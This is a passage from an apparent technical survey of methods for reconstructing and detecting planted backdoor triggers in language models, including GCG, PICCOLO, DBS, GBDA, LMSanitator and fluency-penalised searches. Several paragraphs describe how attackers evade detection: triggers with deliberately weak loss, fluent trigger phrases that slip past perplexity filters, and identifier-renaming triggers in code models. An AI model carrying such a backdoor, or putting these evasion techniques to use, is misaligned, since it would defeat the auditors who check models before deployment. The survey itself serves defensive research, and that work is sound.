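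The starting point mattered much more in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where one model contained 1,000 planted triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won one of its tracks, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that GCG often needed far fewer iterations when it started from a known trigger for a completely unrelated target than when it started from random tokens or ordinary text. Sometimes it needed only one to three.

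Suri similarly noticed that while he was searching for a trigger for one target, the model sometimes produced other planted targets. He then started his searches from known triggers instead of a row of exclamation marks, and added each successful string to the pool of starting points. Together with more attempts per target, this raised his competition score from about 20 to 56 out of 100.

An auditor wouldn't normally have a known trigger to start from, but could use the first working string they find to look for others. This may not help with a model that has only one backdoor. Straznickas and colleagues suspect that the planted triggers were somehow connected inside the model, and a single trigger would have no others to connect to.

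Success also depends heavily on chance. From the same starting trigger, Suri's search sometimes succeeded in fewer than 10 iterations and sometimes failed after more than 100. He therefore stopped each run after 50 iterations and made more attempts, which reduces the iterations spent on failed runs. For example, if half of all runs succeed after 10 iterations and the rest never do, there is one failed run per success on average. Each success then takes a total of 60 iterations with a limit of 50, or 110 with a limit of 100.

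A better search may still not find the planted trigger, because that trigger may not be a local optimum. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from the planted triggers, it stayed at about 33% of them in the model used for the final phase of the competition, and at only 5.5% in an earlier practice model. It moved from the other triggers to nearby strings that produced the target with higher probability.

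### Making the search faster

By tuning GCG's settings, Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time to find a string that produced a given target from 120 seconds to 17 on a single graphics processor. Comparisons between methods can therefore depend heavily on how well each was tuned. Maloyan and colleagues list a REASR of 0.068 for the public GCG code and 0.987 for the winning team's version.

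The team also changed the loss. The usual loss adds up the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens, so a string can score well even if one token remains very unlikely. But if the model always writes its most probable token, a single wrong token spoils the output. Straznickas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the least likely token, using a function called mellowmax:

mellowmax = (1/ω) · log[(1/n) · Σᵢ exp(ω · ℓᵢ)]

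Here ℓᵢ is the negative log-probability of the target's i-th token, n is the number of tokens in the target, and ω is a positive number. The result is close to the average of the ℓᵢ when ω is small and close to the largest of them when ω is large.

Suppose one trigger gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 each. The usual loss, averaged over the tokens, is 0.84 for the first trigger and 0.92 for the second, so a search that minimizes it would choose the first. But with that trigger, the model will probably write something else instead of the third token. Mellowmax with ω set to 1 is 1.40 for the first trigger and 0.92 for the second, so minimizing it would select the second.

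A search can safely stop once the probability of the whole target is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a total loss of about 0.69 or less. Jones and colleagues note that the model is certain to write the target at that point, though searches often succeed well before it.

Probe sampling reduces the computation needed for step 5 of GCG. A small "draft" model scores the candidates and filters out the unpromising ones, so the large model has fewer to test. Maloyan and colleagues cite a speed-up of 5.6 times over ordinary GCG. The gain may be smaller for backdoors, because an unpoisoned draft model has not learned to connect the planted trigger with the target and could discard the tokens the defender is looking for.

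### Searching over whole words

Swapping tokens independently is a problem when a trigger is a rare word that the tokeniser splits into pieces. The encoder BERT, for example, represents "heterogenous" as "het", "ero", "gen" and "ous". A search could easily find some of these pieces and combine them with others into something that isn't a word.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by searching a list of 7,000 words, each stored as a sequence of up to six tokens. The search uses HotFlip's estimate but replaces the whole word at once, so every candidate is a valid word. However, it can't find a word that isn't on the list.

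Like Wei and colleagues' LMSanitator, Patronus looks for backdoors that make a model produce a vector chosen by the attacker. It searches pre-trained encoders, which turn text into vectors for other programs to use. The backdoor survives when someone adapts the encoder to a new task. The defender doesn't know the attacker's vector but can look for its effects. In a poisoned BERT model, texts with the same trigger had almost identical vectors, with an average similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the vectors of clean texts was only 0.08. In a clean model, adding the trigger barely changed the vectors.

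The loss in Patronus rewards candidate words that pull different texts together in this way. The search looks for eight triggers at once by default, and the loss also pushes the vectors for different candidates apart so that they don't all converge on the same backdoor. After each round, the search removes the triggers it has found from the vocabulary and starts again.

Zhao and colleagues flagged 435 of 436 poisoned encoders and none of 15 clean ones. In a separate test, they measured how many of the planted triggers the search recovered. The table gives the ranges across three attacks and the total time for 30 models, with LMSanitator for comparison. LMSanitator searches for vectors instead of words, so its recall presumably counts the backdoors whose vectors it found.

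| Method | Recall, single-token triggers | Hours | Recall, whole-word triggers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patronus, beam search | 99–100% | 12–32 | 77–86% | 15–32 |
| Patronus, greedy search | 89–94% | 2–4 | 59–78% | 3–5 |
| LMSanitator | 90–93% | 20–104 | 61–76% | 24–60 |

The greedy version updates each trigger separately, while beam search looks for combinations that work well together. Both find fewer whole-word triggers. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the backdoor's effect is spread over several tokens, which weakens the gradient for each.

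Only 41% of the single tokens that the search flagged were planted triggers, compared with 83% of the whole words. Zhao and colleagues attribute the false triggers to side effects of planting several triggers in the same model. They found that retraining the model to ignore these false triggers still helped remove the backdoor, because it also weakened the model's response to the real ones.

These results are much better than any in the Trojan Detection Challenge, but the problem was also much easier, because each trigger was a single token or word with a large and consistent effect on the model's output. At the rate of a thousand candidates a second assumed in the previous section, a defender could test all 7,000 words on 50 prompts in about six minutes without using gradients.

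## Optimising soft mixtures of tokens and converting them back

A search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck when two tokens have to change together. Relaxation can avoid this by adjusting every position at once. Each position holds a mixture of tokens instead of a single one, and gradient descent can adjust the proportions because they can change by small amounts. The defender then has to convert the mixtures back into real tokens, and the search often fails at this step. Most of these methods date from 2021 to 2023, and their developers tested them on models much smaller than current ones.

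### Why a good mixture can become a bad string

For one position in the trigger, let eⱼ be the embedding of token j and αⱼ its share of the mixture. The model receives the weighted average:

ē = Σⱼ αⱼ · eⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(wⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(wᵥ)

The formula for αⱼ is the softmax, which turns any list of numbers wⱼ into positive shares that add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the wⱼ. Each position has one number for every token in the vocabulary, so a ten-token trigger for BERT, which has a vocabulary of 30,522, has 305,220 numbers to adjust. If one token's share reaches 1, the average is that token's embedding.

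In the toy model from the earlier sections, the four tokens lie at 0, 1, 3 and 6, and the loss is zero at 1.9. A mixture of 68% token 0 and 32% token 6 averages about 1.9, so its loss is almost zero. But the defender has to choose one token, and these two are the worst available, with losses of 14.44 and 16.81. A mixture of 55% token 1 and 45% token 3 also averages 1.9 and would lead the defender to a better token, but gradient descent doesn't favour it because the loss depends only on the average.

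In real models too, a trigger can become much less effective when its optimised vector is replaced by the nearest real word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) describes a sentiment classifier with the planted trigger "immensity". Optimising an embedding directly produced a vector that changed the classifier's answer on all 20 test sentences. The nearest real word to that vector was "lankan", which worked on only 25% of them.

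Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, attribute this to training. A model learns only from the embeddings of real tokens, so its behaviour at other points is largely undefined. When they optimised plain mixtures, the loss became extremely small on both a clean model and a poisoned one, so a defender relying on that loss would flag both.

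### Taking the gradient at the nearest token

PEZ, the method from *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, converts vectors to real tokens during the search instead of at the end. It keeps an unconstrained continuous vector for each position instead of a mixture of tokens. As Maloyan and colleagues describe it, each step finds the real token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the vectors.

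Suppose PEZ starts at token 0 in the toy model and moves by a tenth of the gradient at each step. The gradient at token 0 is −15.2, so the vector moves to 1.52. The nearest token is now 1, where the gradient is −7.2, so the vector moves to 2.24. The nearest token is then 3, which is the best of the four.

A simpler method would replace the vector itself with the nearest token after each step. It would reach token 1 and stay there, because the next step only moves it to 1.72, where the nearest token is still 1. PEZ gets further because it keeps the continuous vector between steps, so steps that are each too small to reach another token can add up.

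But PEZ may not settle on one string. In the toy model, the vector goes on to 2.02, 1.80 and 2.52, so the nearest token keeps alternating between 1 and 3. A step can also raise the loss, because PEZ applies each gradient at a different point from the one where it was computed. The defender should therefore save the best string found. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does this when using PEZ to find a text prompt that matches an image. It runs 3,000 steps and returns the prompt with the highest similarity score.

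*AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses PEZ as a baseline for prompts that help a model classify images, which is a different task from finding a planted trigger.

### Sampling tokens during the search

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) treats the shares as probabilities. Its method, GBDA, looks for probabilities that give a low average loss when tokens are drawn from them. This rules out the misleading mixture in the toy model, because drawing token 0 with a probability of 68% and token 6 with 32% gives an average loss of about 15.2, even though the loss of the average embedding is almost zero.

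Drawing a token is an abrupt choice, so gradients can't pass through it. GBDA replaces it with an approximation, the Gumbel-softmax:

α̃ⱼ = exp((wⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((wᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

Here gⱼ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose there are two tokens with equal values of w, and the noise is 2 higher for one of them. That token's share is 88% when T is 1 and 98% when T is 0.5. As T approaches zero, the result approaches a single token drawn with the softmax probabilities. At a low temperature the model therefore receives something close to a real token, but the gradient can still reach the wⱼ.

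Searching over probabilities can also help with tokens that depend on each other. In the earlier two-position example, the loss is 1 for AA, 5 for AB or BA, and 0 for BB. If both positions start with equal probabilities for A and B, the average loss is 2.75. Shifting both towards B lowers it, so gradient descent moves towards BB. But if each position starts with a 90% probability of A, gradient descent moves towards AA.

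Some of the strings drawn may not work even after a successful search, because the method minimises an approximate loss. Guo and colleagues therefore draw strings one at a time and test each on the model until one works or they reach a set limit. They cut a BERT news classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, using extra loss terms to keep the text fluent and close in meaning to the original.

GBDA could alter each text differently. Liu and colleagues adapted it to look for one trigger that works on many texts. They tested the tokens with the largest shares of the mixture, as well as combinations of those tokens. On sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme, the adapted version distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with 65–79% accuracy. About half the models were clean, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

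### Lowering the temperature in stages

Shen and colleagues' method, DBS, also uses a temperature but leaves out the Gumbel noise. It computes the shares as:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σᵥ exp(wᵥ/λ)

Lowering the temperature λ pushes each mixture towards a single token. For example, if two tokens have w values of 2 and 1, their shares are 62% and 38% at λ = 2, and 98% and 2% at λ = 0.25.

If the search starts at a low temperature, the loss has many steep peaks and gradient descent tends to stop at a token that performs badly. At a high temperature the loss is smoother, but the search ends at mixtures of tokens. DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it only while the search is going well.

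To judge this, DBS relies on an unusual feature of backdoors. In most optimisation problems, there is no easy way to tell whether a better solution exists elsewhere. But an attacker trains the model to respond strongly to the planted trigger, so the trigger's loss should be very small. If the search stops at a higher loss, it has probably gone to the wrong place. DBS works as follows:

1. Adjust the wⱼ by gradient descent for a fixed number of passes over the clean examples.
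2. If the loss is below a chosen bound, halve the temperature.
3. Otherwise, multiply the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and add random noise to the wⱼ.
4. If every position holds a single token and the loss is below the bound, save the string as a candidate trigger.
5. Repeat until the search has made 200 passes.

For example, the temperature might fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the loss might then rise above the bound. DBS would raise the temperature to 1.25, where the loss is smoother, and continue from a randomly shifted position.

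Shen and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, testing 20 poisoned and 20 clean models for each of three tasks. The full method was 93–98% accurate. Without the temperature changes, accuracy fell to 60–63%, because the search found low-loss mixtures in many clean models. Without backtracking (step 3), accuracy was 85–90%, and most of the errors were missed backdoors.

They also ran DBS on 1,548 TrojAI models. (The paper's introduction gives 1,584, but the counts for the individual tasks add up to 1,548.) The table compares its accuracy on the test sets with that of the token-swapping search by Wallace and colleagues and that of ASCC, a mixture method that keeps the temperature fixed and penalises mixtures spread over many tokens.

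| Task | DBS | Token swapping | ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Labelling names | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% |
| Answering questions | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% |

DBS took between three and ten minutes per model, about as long as the other two methods. Token swapping can probably do better than this comparison shows, because Shen and colleagues gave it a shortlist of one token instead of the usual 20.

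Like Sur and colleagues, Shen and colleagues needed labelled models to set a detection threshold. They flagged a model if its lowest loss fell below this threshold, which they chose using a quarter of the training models. For sentiment classifiers, they also used a clean model to rule out words that would change any classifier's answer.

Natural trojans in clean models can also produce a low loss. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that adding "tomatoes" to film reviews changed an ordinary sentiment classifier's answer on 90% of the test examples.

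Shen and colleagues tested DBS against three stealthier attacks on another 120 models, half of them poisoned. In one, the attacker trained the model to respond only when every token of the trigger was present. This leaves a much smaller region of low loss for the search to find, and accuracy fell to 87.5%. The other two attacks used sentence structure and word substitutions as triggers. DBS detected them with 95% and 100% accuracy, although no fixed string could fully describe such a trigger. These figures may be optimistic, because Shen and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds after seeing the losses.

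An attacker who knows about DBS can partly evade it by keeping the trigger's loss from becoming very small, but this makes the backdoor less reliable. Shen and colleagues simulated this by no longer training the model to reduce the loss on poisoned examples once it reached a set level. At a level of 1, detection accuracy fell to 55–65%, but the trigger's success rate also fell, to 43–53%. At 0.5, the trigger still worked 79–85% of the time, and detection accuracy was 80–85%.

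### Keeping the tokens of a word together

Optimising mixtures of tokens also works less well when the tokeniser splits the trigger word, as it splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". When Liu and colleagues ran GBDA on the model with this trigger, the tokens with the largest shares at the three positions were "im", "van" and "duty". These tokens worked on only 70% of the inputs, compared with 100% for the planted word. Combinations of the ten most likely tokens from each position did no better.

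PICCOLO, Liu and colleagues' own method, mixes whole words instead. It uses a list of 7,000 common words and stores each one as a sequence of seven tokens, with padding in front of shorter words. If x is the vector of word shares, the embeddings are:

e = x · M₁ · M₂

The matrix M₁ turns words into tokens, and M₂ turns tokens into embeddings. If "immensity" has a share of 0.6, it contributes 0.6 to each of "im", "men" and "sity" at their own positions. Gradient descent can't increase one of these contributions without increasing the others. If a single word has a share of 1, the formula gives that word's exact embeddings.

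PICCOLO also constrains gradient descent less than a softmax would. Each share can vary independently between 0 and 1, and PICCOLO rescales the shares to add up to 1 only every 30 passes. Liu and colleagues found that rescaling at every pass stopped the real trigger words from standing out.

The search optimises two word vectors, takes the 10 or 20 likeliest words from each, and tests them singly and in pairs. If any of these changes the model's answer on more than 90% of the clean examples, PICCOLO flags the model. A long trigger may fail this test, because one or two of its words may not be enough to set it off. PICCOLO therefore also tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the words found:

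1. Insert the word into half of a set of sentences, and record the vector that the model passes to its final classifying layers for each sentence.
2. Train a simple linear classifier to tell from this vector whether the word is present. Its weights θᵢ show which entries in the vector reveal the word.
3. Vary each entry across its normal range and measure how much the score for the suspected target class changes relative to the original class. This gives the entry's importance, Iᵢ.
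4. Compute Σᵢ θᵢ · Iᵢ. The result is large if the entries that reveal the word also have a strong influence on the target class.

PICCOLO flags the model if a word scores above 170 on the sensitivity test, a threshold that Liu and colleagues set by experiment. One poisoned model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair of words from it worked reliably, but "belief" scored 193. The most likely word in a clean model scored at most 119.

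Liu and colleagues evaluated PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them poisoned. Accuracy was 86–92% on the TrojAI sentiment classifiers and 85–98% on models that label names. In the TrojAI round with the longest triggers, PICCOLO detected 96% of the models with single-character triggers but only 68% of those with phrase or sentence triggers.

All the main parts of the method helped. On the test set from another round, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 81.9% without the word encoding and to 76.9% without the sensitivity test. It fell to 77.6% when Liu and colleagues replaced the looser scaling with a softmax.

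A defender can detect a poisoned model this way without recovering its whole trigger. Liu and colleagues examined 24 poisoned models. In 21 of them, PICCOLO's 20 most likely words included at least one word from the trigger, compared with six for GBDA. To reconstruct the full trigger, a defender would still have to find any remaining words and their order.

PICCOLO also depends on its word list. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers using words outside the list, the detection rate was 53–58%. Larger lists that included those words raised the rate to 83–87%, but the researchers' graphics processor didn't have enough memory for more than 21,000 words.

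### Backdoors that aren't tied to one task

PICCOLO and DBS need a target class, but the vector-based backdoors in general-purpose models don't have one. Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 12 such models, each with six backdoors. They attached a four-class news classifier to each model and ran the search five times per class.

Only 8 of the 240 runs converged, and none found a planted trigger. Wei and colleagues mapped the loss around a solution and found a small region of low loss surrounded by steep peaks. They also suggest that PICCOLO's word encoding makes the search harder by adding layers in front of the model. Some runs may have had no planted trigger to find, since the attacker's six vectors need not cover all four classes.

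Wei and colleagues didn't test DBS but expect it to fail for the same reason, arguing that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out poor solutions. This isn't quite right, because DBS has no word-encoding layers and its changing temperature also alters the loss that gradient descent follows.

LMSanitator inserts seven free embeddings into clean sentences and adjusts them so that the model's output has two properties typical of the attacker's vectors. The output should be far from what an unaltered input would produce and nearly the same for different sentences. A third loss term pushes the search away from vectors it has already found.

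This search often fails too. On one large model with a single backdoor, it converged only about once in 20 attempts, so LMSanitator restarts the search many times from different embeddings. It then discards results that rely on embedding values outside the normal range or whose outputs still vary too much between sentences.

In the comparison with PICCOLO, LMSanitator found 33 of the 72 planted vectors, including at least one in every model, with the same number of runs. In a separate test on 960 models, half of them poisoned, it classified 92.8% correctly. It avoids the projection gap because both the embeddings it adjusts and the output it searches for are continuous.

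### Larger language models

The evidence for DBS and PICCOLO comes mainly from small classifiers, where the defender can try each class as the target. Results on newer models are less encouraging. In a 2026 comparison covered in a later section, both methods recovered few of the planted tokens. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But they conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and too computationally demanding, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

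## Keeping the reconstructed text fluent and plausible

Most of the searches described so far accept any string that lowers the loss, so they usually return gibberish. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden has good reasons to choose an ordinary phrase, so a defender can restrict the search to strings that someone might plausibly write. But if the attacker did not choose an ordinary phrase, this restriction can steer the search away from the planted trigger.

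### Why attackers choose ordinary phrases

Rare strings are conspicuous when someone uses them. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a filter that looks for them in incoming text, using a language model's perplexity. If the language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ ]

The quantity in square brackets is the average negative log-likelihood in nats per token. A text with a value of 4 has a perplexity of about 55, and one with a value of 9 has a perplexity of about 8,100.

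ONION deletes each word in turn and gives it a suspicion score:

score of word i = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without word i

ONION scores each word by how much more fluent the sentence becomes without it, and removes words that score above a threshold before the model receives the text. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", the sentence becomes much more fluent without "cf", so "cf" gets a high score. On a film-review classifier with rare-word triggers, ONION cut the attack success rate from 100% to 38%. The backdoor always worked when ONION missed the trigger word, and worked 18% of the time when ONION removed it. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 ordinary words from each clean review, but this lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

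Ordinary phrases are harder to filter out because their words fit together. Deleting "me" from "Tell me seriously" leaves "Tell seriously", which is probably more surprising than the original, so "me" would get a low or negative score. In Li and colleagues' tests for *CSO-LLM*, ONION detected the trigger "mb" but not "Tell me seriously". When Qi and colleagues used a whole sentence as the trigger for the film-review classifier, ONION lowered the attack's success rate only to 76%. On news articles, however, the success rate with ONION was lower for a sentence (37%) than for rare words (52%). This may be because the attacker put five rare words into each article, and ONION had to find them all.

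More recent attacks also get past the filter. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports success rates of 98–100% after filtering for two attacks on news classifiers, although a third fell to 26–50%. *TrapVLA* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that control robots, used GPT-5.4 to write triggers meant to fit naturally before an instruction. In one comparison, adding "From the robot's perspective," slightly lowered the instructions' perplexity, so a filter that looks for raised perplexity would not detect it.

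### Adding a fluency penalty

A defender can build the preference for ordinary phrases into the loss. Let L(z) be the target loss of a string z, and let N(z) be its negative log-likelihood per token under a language model. The search then becomes:

minimise over z:  L(z) + λ · N(z)

The number λ sets how much target loss the defender will accept in exchange for fluency. Suppose the attacker planted a plain phrase with a target loss of 0.25 and 4.0 nats per token, and the search also finds gibberish with a target loss of 0.10 and 9.0 nats per token. Without a fluency penalty, the gibberish has the lower loss. With the penalty, the phrase has the lower total loss only if 0.25 + 4λ < 0.10 + 9λ, so λ must be greater than 0.03.

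Now suppose the attacker planted "cf" in another model, where it has a target loss of 0.02 and 11.0 nats per token, and the other two strings work as well as before.

| String | Target loss | Nats per token | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Plain phrase | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "cf" | 0.02 | 11.0 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

At λ = 0.05, the search finds the planted phrase in the first model but ranks the planted "cf" last in the second. Only a λ between 0.03 and about 0.033 would give the right answer for both, and the defender cannot know that range.

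The penalty works much like a prior in Bayesian statistics, which is a belief, held before seeing the evidence, about which answers are likely. Minimising the total is the same as maximising exp(−L(z)) · exp(−λ · N(z)). The first factor measures how well the string works, and the second is larger for strings to which the language model assigns higher probability. The defender in effect assumes that the attacker's trigger resembles text the language model would produce.

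Researchers often plant triggers that aren't fluent text. The triggers in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) are sequences of three random words. Maloyan and colleagues' examples include both a readable instruction about nature and culture and a string of 21 random letters and digits. A penalty on unlikely text that is strong enough to favour the instruction could rule out the random string.

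The result can also depend on whether the penalty uses the average negative log-likelihood per token or the total. Suppose "cf" is one token and the other strings in the table have five each. With the total, the scores at λ = 0.05 are 0.57 for "cf", 1.25 for the phrase and 2.35 for the gibberish, so "cf" ranks first. Unlike the average, the total favours short strings. If every candidate has the same length, both penalties give the same ranking once λ is adjusted.

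A defender who can also filter incoming prompts has more reason to use a large λ, because ONION would catch some of the rare strings that the search is likely to miss. But an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe before anyone uses it can't rely on this filtering.

### Fluency, grammar and meaning

Perplexity measures fluency, and a fluent string can still have the wrong meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives these perplexities under GPT-2:

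| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

A fluency penalty would prefer "bad" to "goodd" as a replacement for "good", even though the misspelling keeps the meaning and "bad" reverses it.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing either. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence with an unusual use of the word "carrot" had the highest. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that perplexity agreed closely with people's ratings of fluency on a small set of examples (correlation 0.94). They still excluded texts above 9 nats per token and those below 3, because such low values often indicate repetition.

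Grammar can be a separate requirement in the search. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) modifies Wallace and colleagues' token-swapping search so that each three-word string must match a common part-of-speech pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. It also adds a perplexity penalty and keeps the best five strings at each step. One resulting trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage".

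The requirement did little to weaken the triggers. On positive film reviews, the constrained search cut a classifier's accuracy from 91% to as low as 4%, compared with 9% for the original search. Since the original search could have chosen the same words, it must have stopped at a poor solution. On negative reviews, the constrained search did slightly worse, cutting accuracy to 12% compared with 9%. But nobody had planted a backdoor in this classifier, and the triggers consisted of emotionally charged words that would sway almost any sentiment classifier. A search can therefore return a grammatical phrase that has nothing to do with a backdoor.

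Arockiaraj and colleagues penalised perplexity instead of its logarithm, with a weight of 0.00005. Reducing a string's perplexity from 50,000 to 500 therefore improves its score by about 2.5, but a further reduction to 50 adds only about 0.02. This penalty rejects the worst gibberish but barely distinguishes an awkward phrase from a natural one. A penalty on the logarithm would improve the score equally for every tenfold reduction.

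Closeness in meaning requires a reference text. GBDA, the method by Guo and colleagues that searches over token probabilities, includes terms for both fluency and meaning. Its full loss is:

loss = E[ ℓ(π̃) + λ_lm · NLL(π̃) + λ_sim · (1 − R(x, π̃)) ]

Here π̃ is a soft mixture of tokens drawn by Gumbel-softmax sampling, and E is the average over such draws. The term ℓ falls to zero once the classifier prefers a wrong answer by a chosen margin. NLL is the total negative log-likelihood of the altered text. R is a similarity measure called BERTScore, which compares the altered text with the original text x:

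R = Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

The vectors vᵢ and v′ⱼ represent the tokens of the original and altered texts in context. BERTScore matches each original token with the most similar token in the altered text and adds up the similarities, giving rarer tokens larger weights wᵢ. Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and chose λ_sim from between 20 and 200.

In one of the paper's examples, a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, the search without the fluency term changed "accession talks" to "accessrage negotiations". With the term, the altered text contained only real words, such as "Barcelona" in place of "Turkey". Both versions made the classifier label the story as business news.

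GBDA starts from a text x and tries to preserve its meaning, but a defender usually has no such text, because the planted trigger is what they are trying to find. The defender can instead compare a clean prompt with the same prompt plus a candidate trigger, and prefer candidates that change the meaning little. This helps find triggers that are unobtrusive in a prompt, but it can't show whether a candidate means the same as the planted phrase.

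A fluency term can pass gradients back to the tokens only if the language model that scores fluency uses the same tokeniser as the model being examined. BERT doesn't predict the next token in a text, so Guo and colleagues had to train a separate language model with BERT's tokeniser.

### Limiting the vocabulary

A simpler way to keep the text plausible is to restrict the search to a list of tokens or words. Li and colleagues use a list of English tokens, and PICCOLO and Patronus use 7,000-word lists. Unlike a penalty, a list excludes rare strings no matter how low their target loss is.

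Such a list can easily cover the wrong language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted three-word Latin triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German. A search over English words would miss these triggers, and a penalty based on English text would also steer the search away from them.

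A word list and a fluency penalty can also favour different triggers. A search limited to dictionary words could find a trigger made of three random English words, but a strong fluency penalty would work against it because the words don't belong together.

Restrictions on the search have a firmer basis in computer code than a guess about style, because one misplaced token can stop a program from running. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that plants triggers by renaming identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions. The attack first analyses the program's structure to find the names it can change, then searches over token probabilities, setting the probability to zero for anything that isn't a valid name.

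A defender could use the same restriction, searching only over names, to look for triggers of this kind. This would fail against an attacker who inserts dead code, meaning instructions that never run, because the trigger is then a whole statement. Chang and colleagues cite the example of a condition that requires the sine of 0.7 to be less than −1, which is impossible.

Filters for code have the same weakness as filters for prose. One defence, KillBadCode, looks for tokens whose removal makes the code more natural, much as ONION does with words. When the attacker and the victim used different datasets, the renaming attack still succeeded 73% of the time on average after defences were applied, while attacks with fixed triggers failed.

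### Searching along the trade-off

Since the right λ is unknown, a defender can search with several values at once. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, developed a method for this called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). They used it to find fluent prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of an ordinary model. For a prompt z, let f(z) be the strength of the effect. EPO tries to maximise:

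f(z) − λ · N(z)

A defender could set f to the log-probability of a suspected target, which would make this the penalised search above with its signs reversed. EPO extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and works as follows:

1. Start with eight strings of 12 random tokens and eight values of λ, from 0.1 to 10.
2. Make 32 copies of each string, and swap one token in each as GCG does.
3. Measure the effect and fluency of all 256 copies, and keep the best one for each value of λ. The same copy can win for several values.
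4. Repeat for 300 iterations. Every 30 iterations, discard all the strings except one that scores best for a random λ, and continue from there.

The restarts in step 4 are meant to let the search escape local optima. With a single string and λ set to zero, the method reduces to GCG.

The output is a Pareto frontier, a set of strings for which the search found no alternative that is both more fluent and more effective. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to make the model Pythia-12B predict "dog" as the next token without using the word "dog" in the prompt. The table gives part of the frontier. The effect is the model's raw score for "dog" minus its highest score for any other token, so "dog" is the most likely next token when the effect is positive.

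| Effect | Perplexity | String |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 0.97 | 91 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | A string that begins "canine reading Bh triv" |

A defender can look through such a list for words that keep appearing, such as "canine" here. The most effective string is nearly unreadable, but the more fluent ones make it easier to see what the model is responding to.

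Cross-entropy is at best a rough guide to plausibility. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token extracts from Pythia's training data and found an average of 3.7 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treated anything below 6 nats (a perplexity of about 400) as normal. The string "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" falls within that range, though few attackers would choose it as an innocent-looking phrase.

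Results also vary from run to run. In 60 runs started from different random strings, the strongest activation of one neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among strings below 5 nats per token, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A defender would need to repeat the search before concluding that no fluent string has an effect.

### Drawing replacements from a language model

Another way to keep text fluent is to let a language model suggest the replacements. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Several attacks on text classifiers hide one word at a time, try the model's suggestions, and keep the one that misleads the classifier most. Guo and colleagues point out that this kind of search has to change words one at a time in an arbitrary order, so it can miss changes that work only in combination.

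Graham and colleagues combined this approach with gradients. Their method, EPO-Inpainting, runs EPO for 15 iterations and then freezes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the effect. It also freezes some others at random to preserve the sentence's structure. A language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text then replaces the rest. This changes many tokens at once, which can free the search from a local optimum. A second variant, EPO-Assist, prompts GPT-4o every 50 iterations to write new candidates based on the strings found so far.

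In tests on 205 internal features of language models, EPO-Inpainting found a stronger fluent prompt than ordinary EPO for 60% of the features, and EPO-Assist did so for 57%. These tests had no planted trigger to recover. Freezing the most useful tokens also requires a separate score for each token, which isn't always available and may mean little if the trigger works only as a whole.

Drawing words from a language model creates the same bias as a fluency penalty, because the search never tests "cf" if the model doesn't generate it. This bias is harder to see because there is no λ to adjust.

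### Effects on recovery

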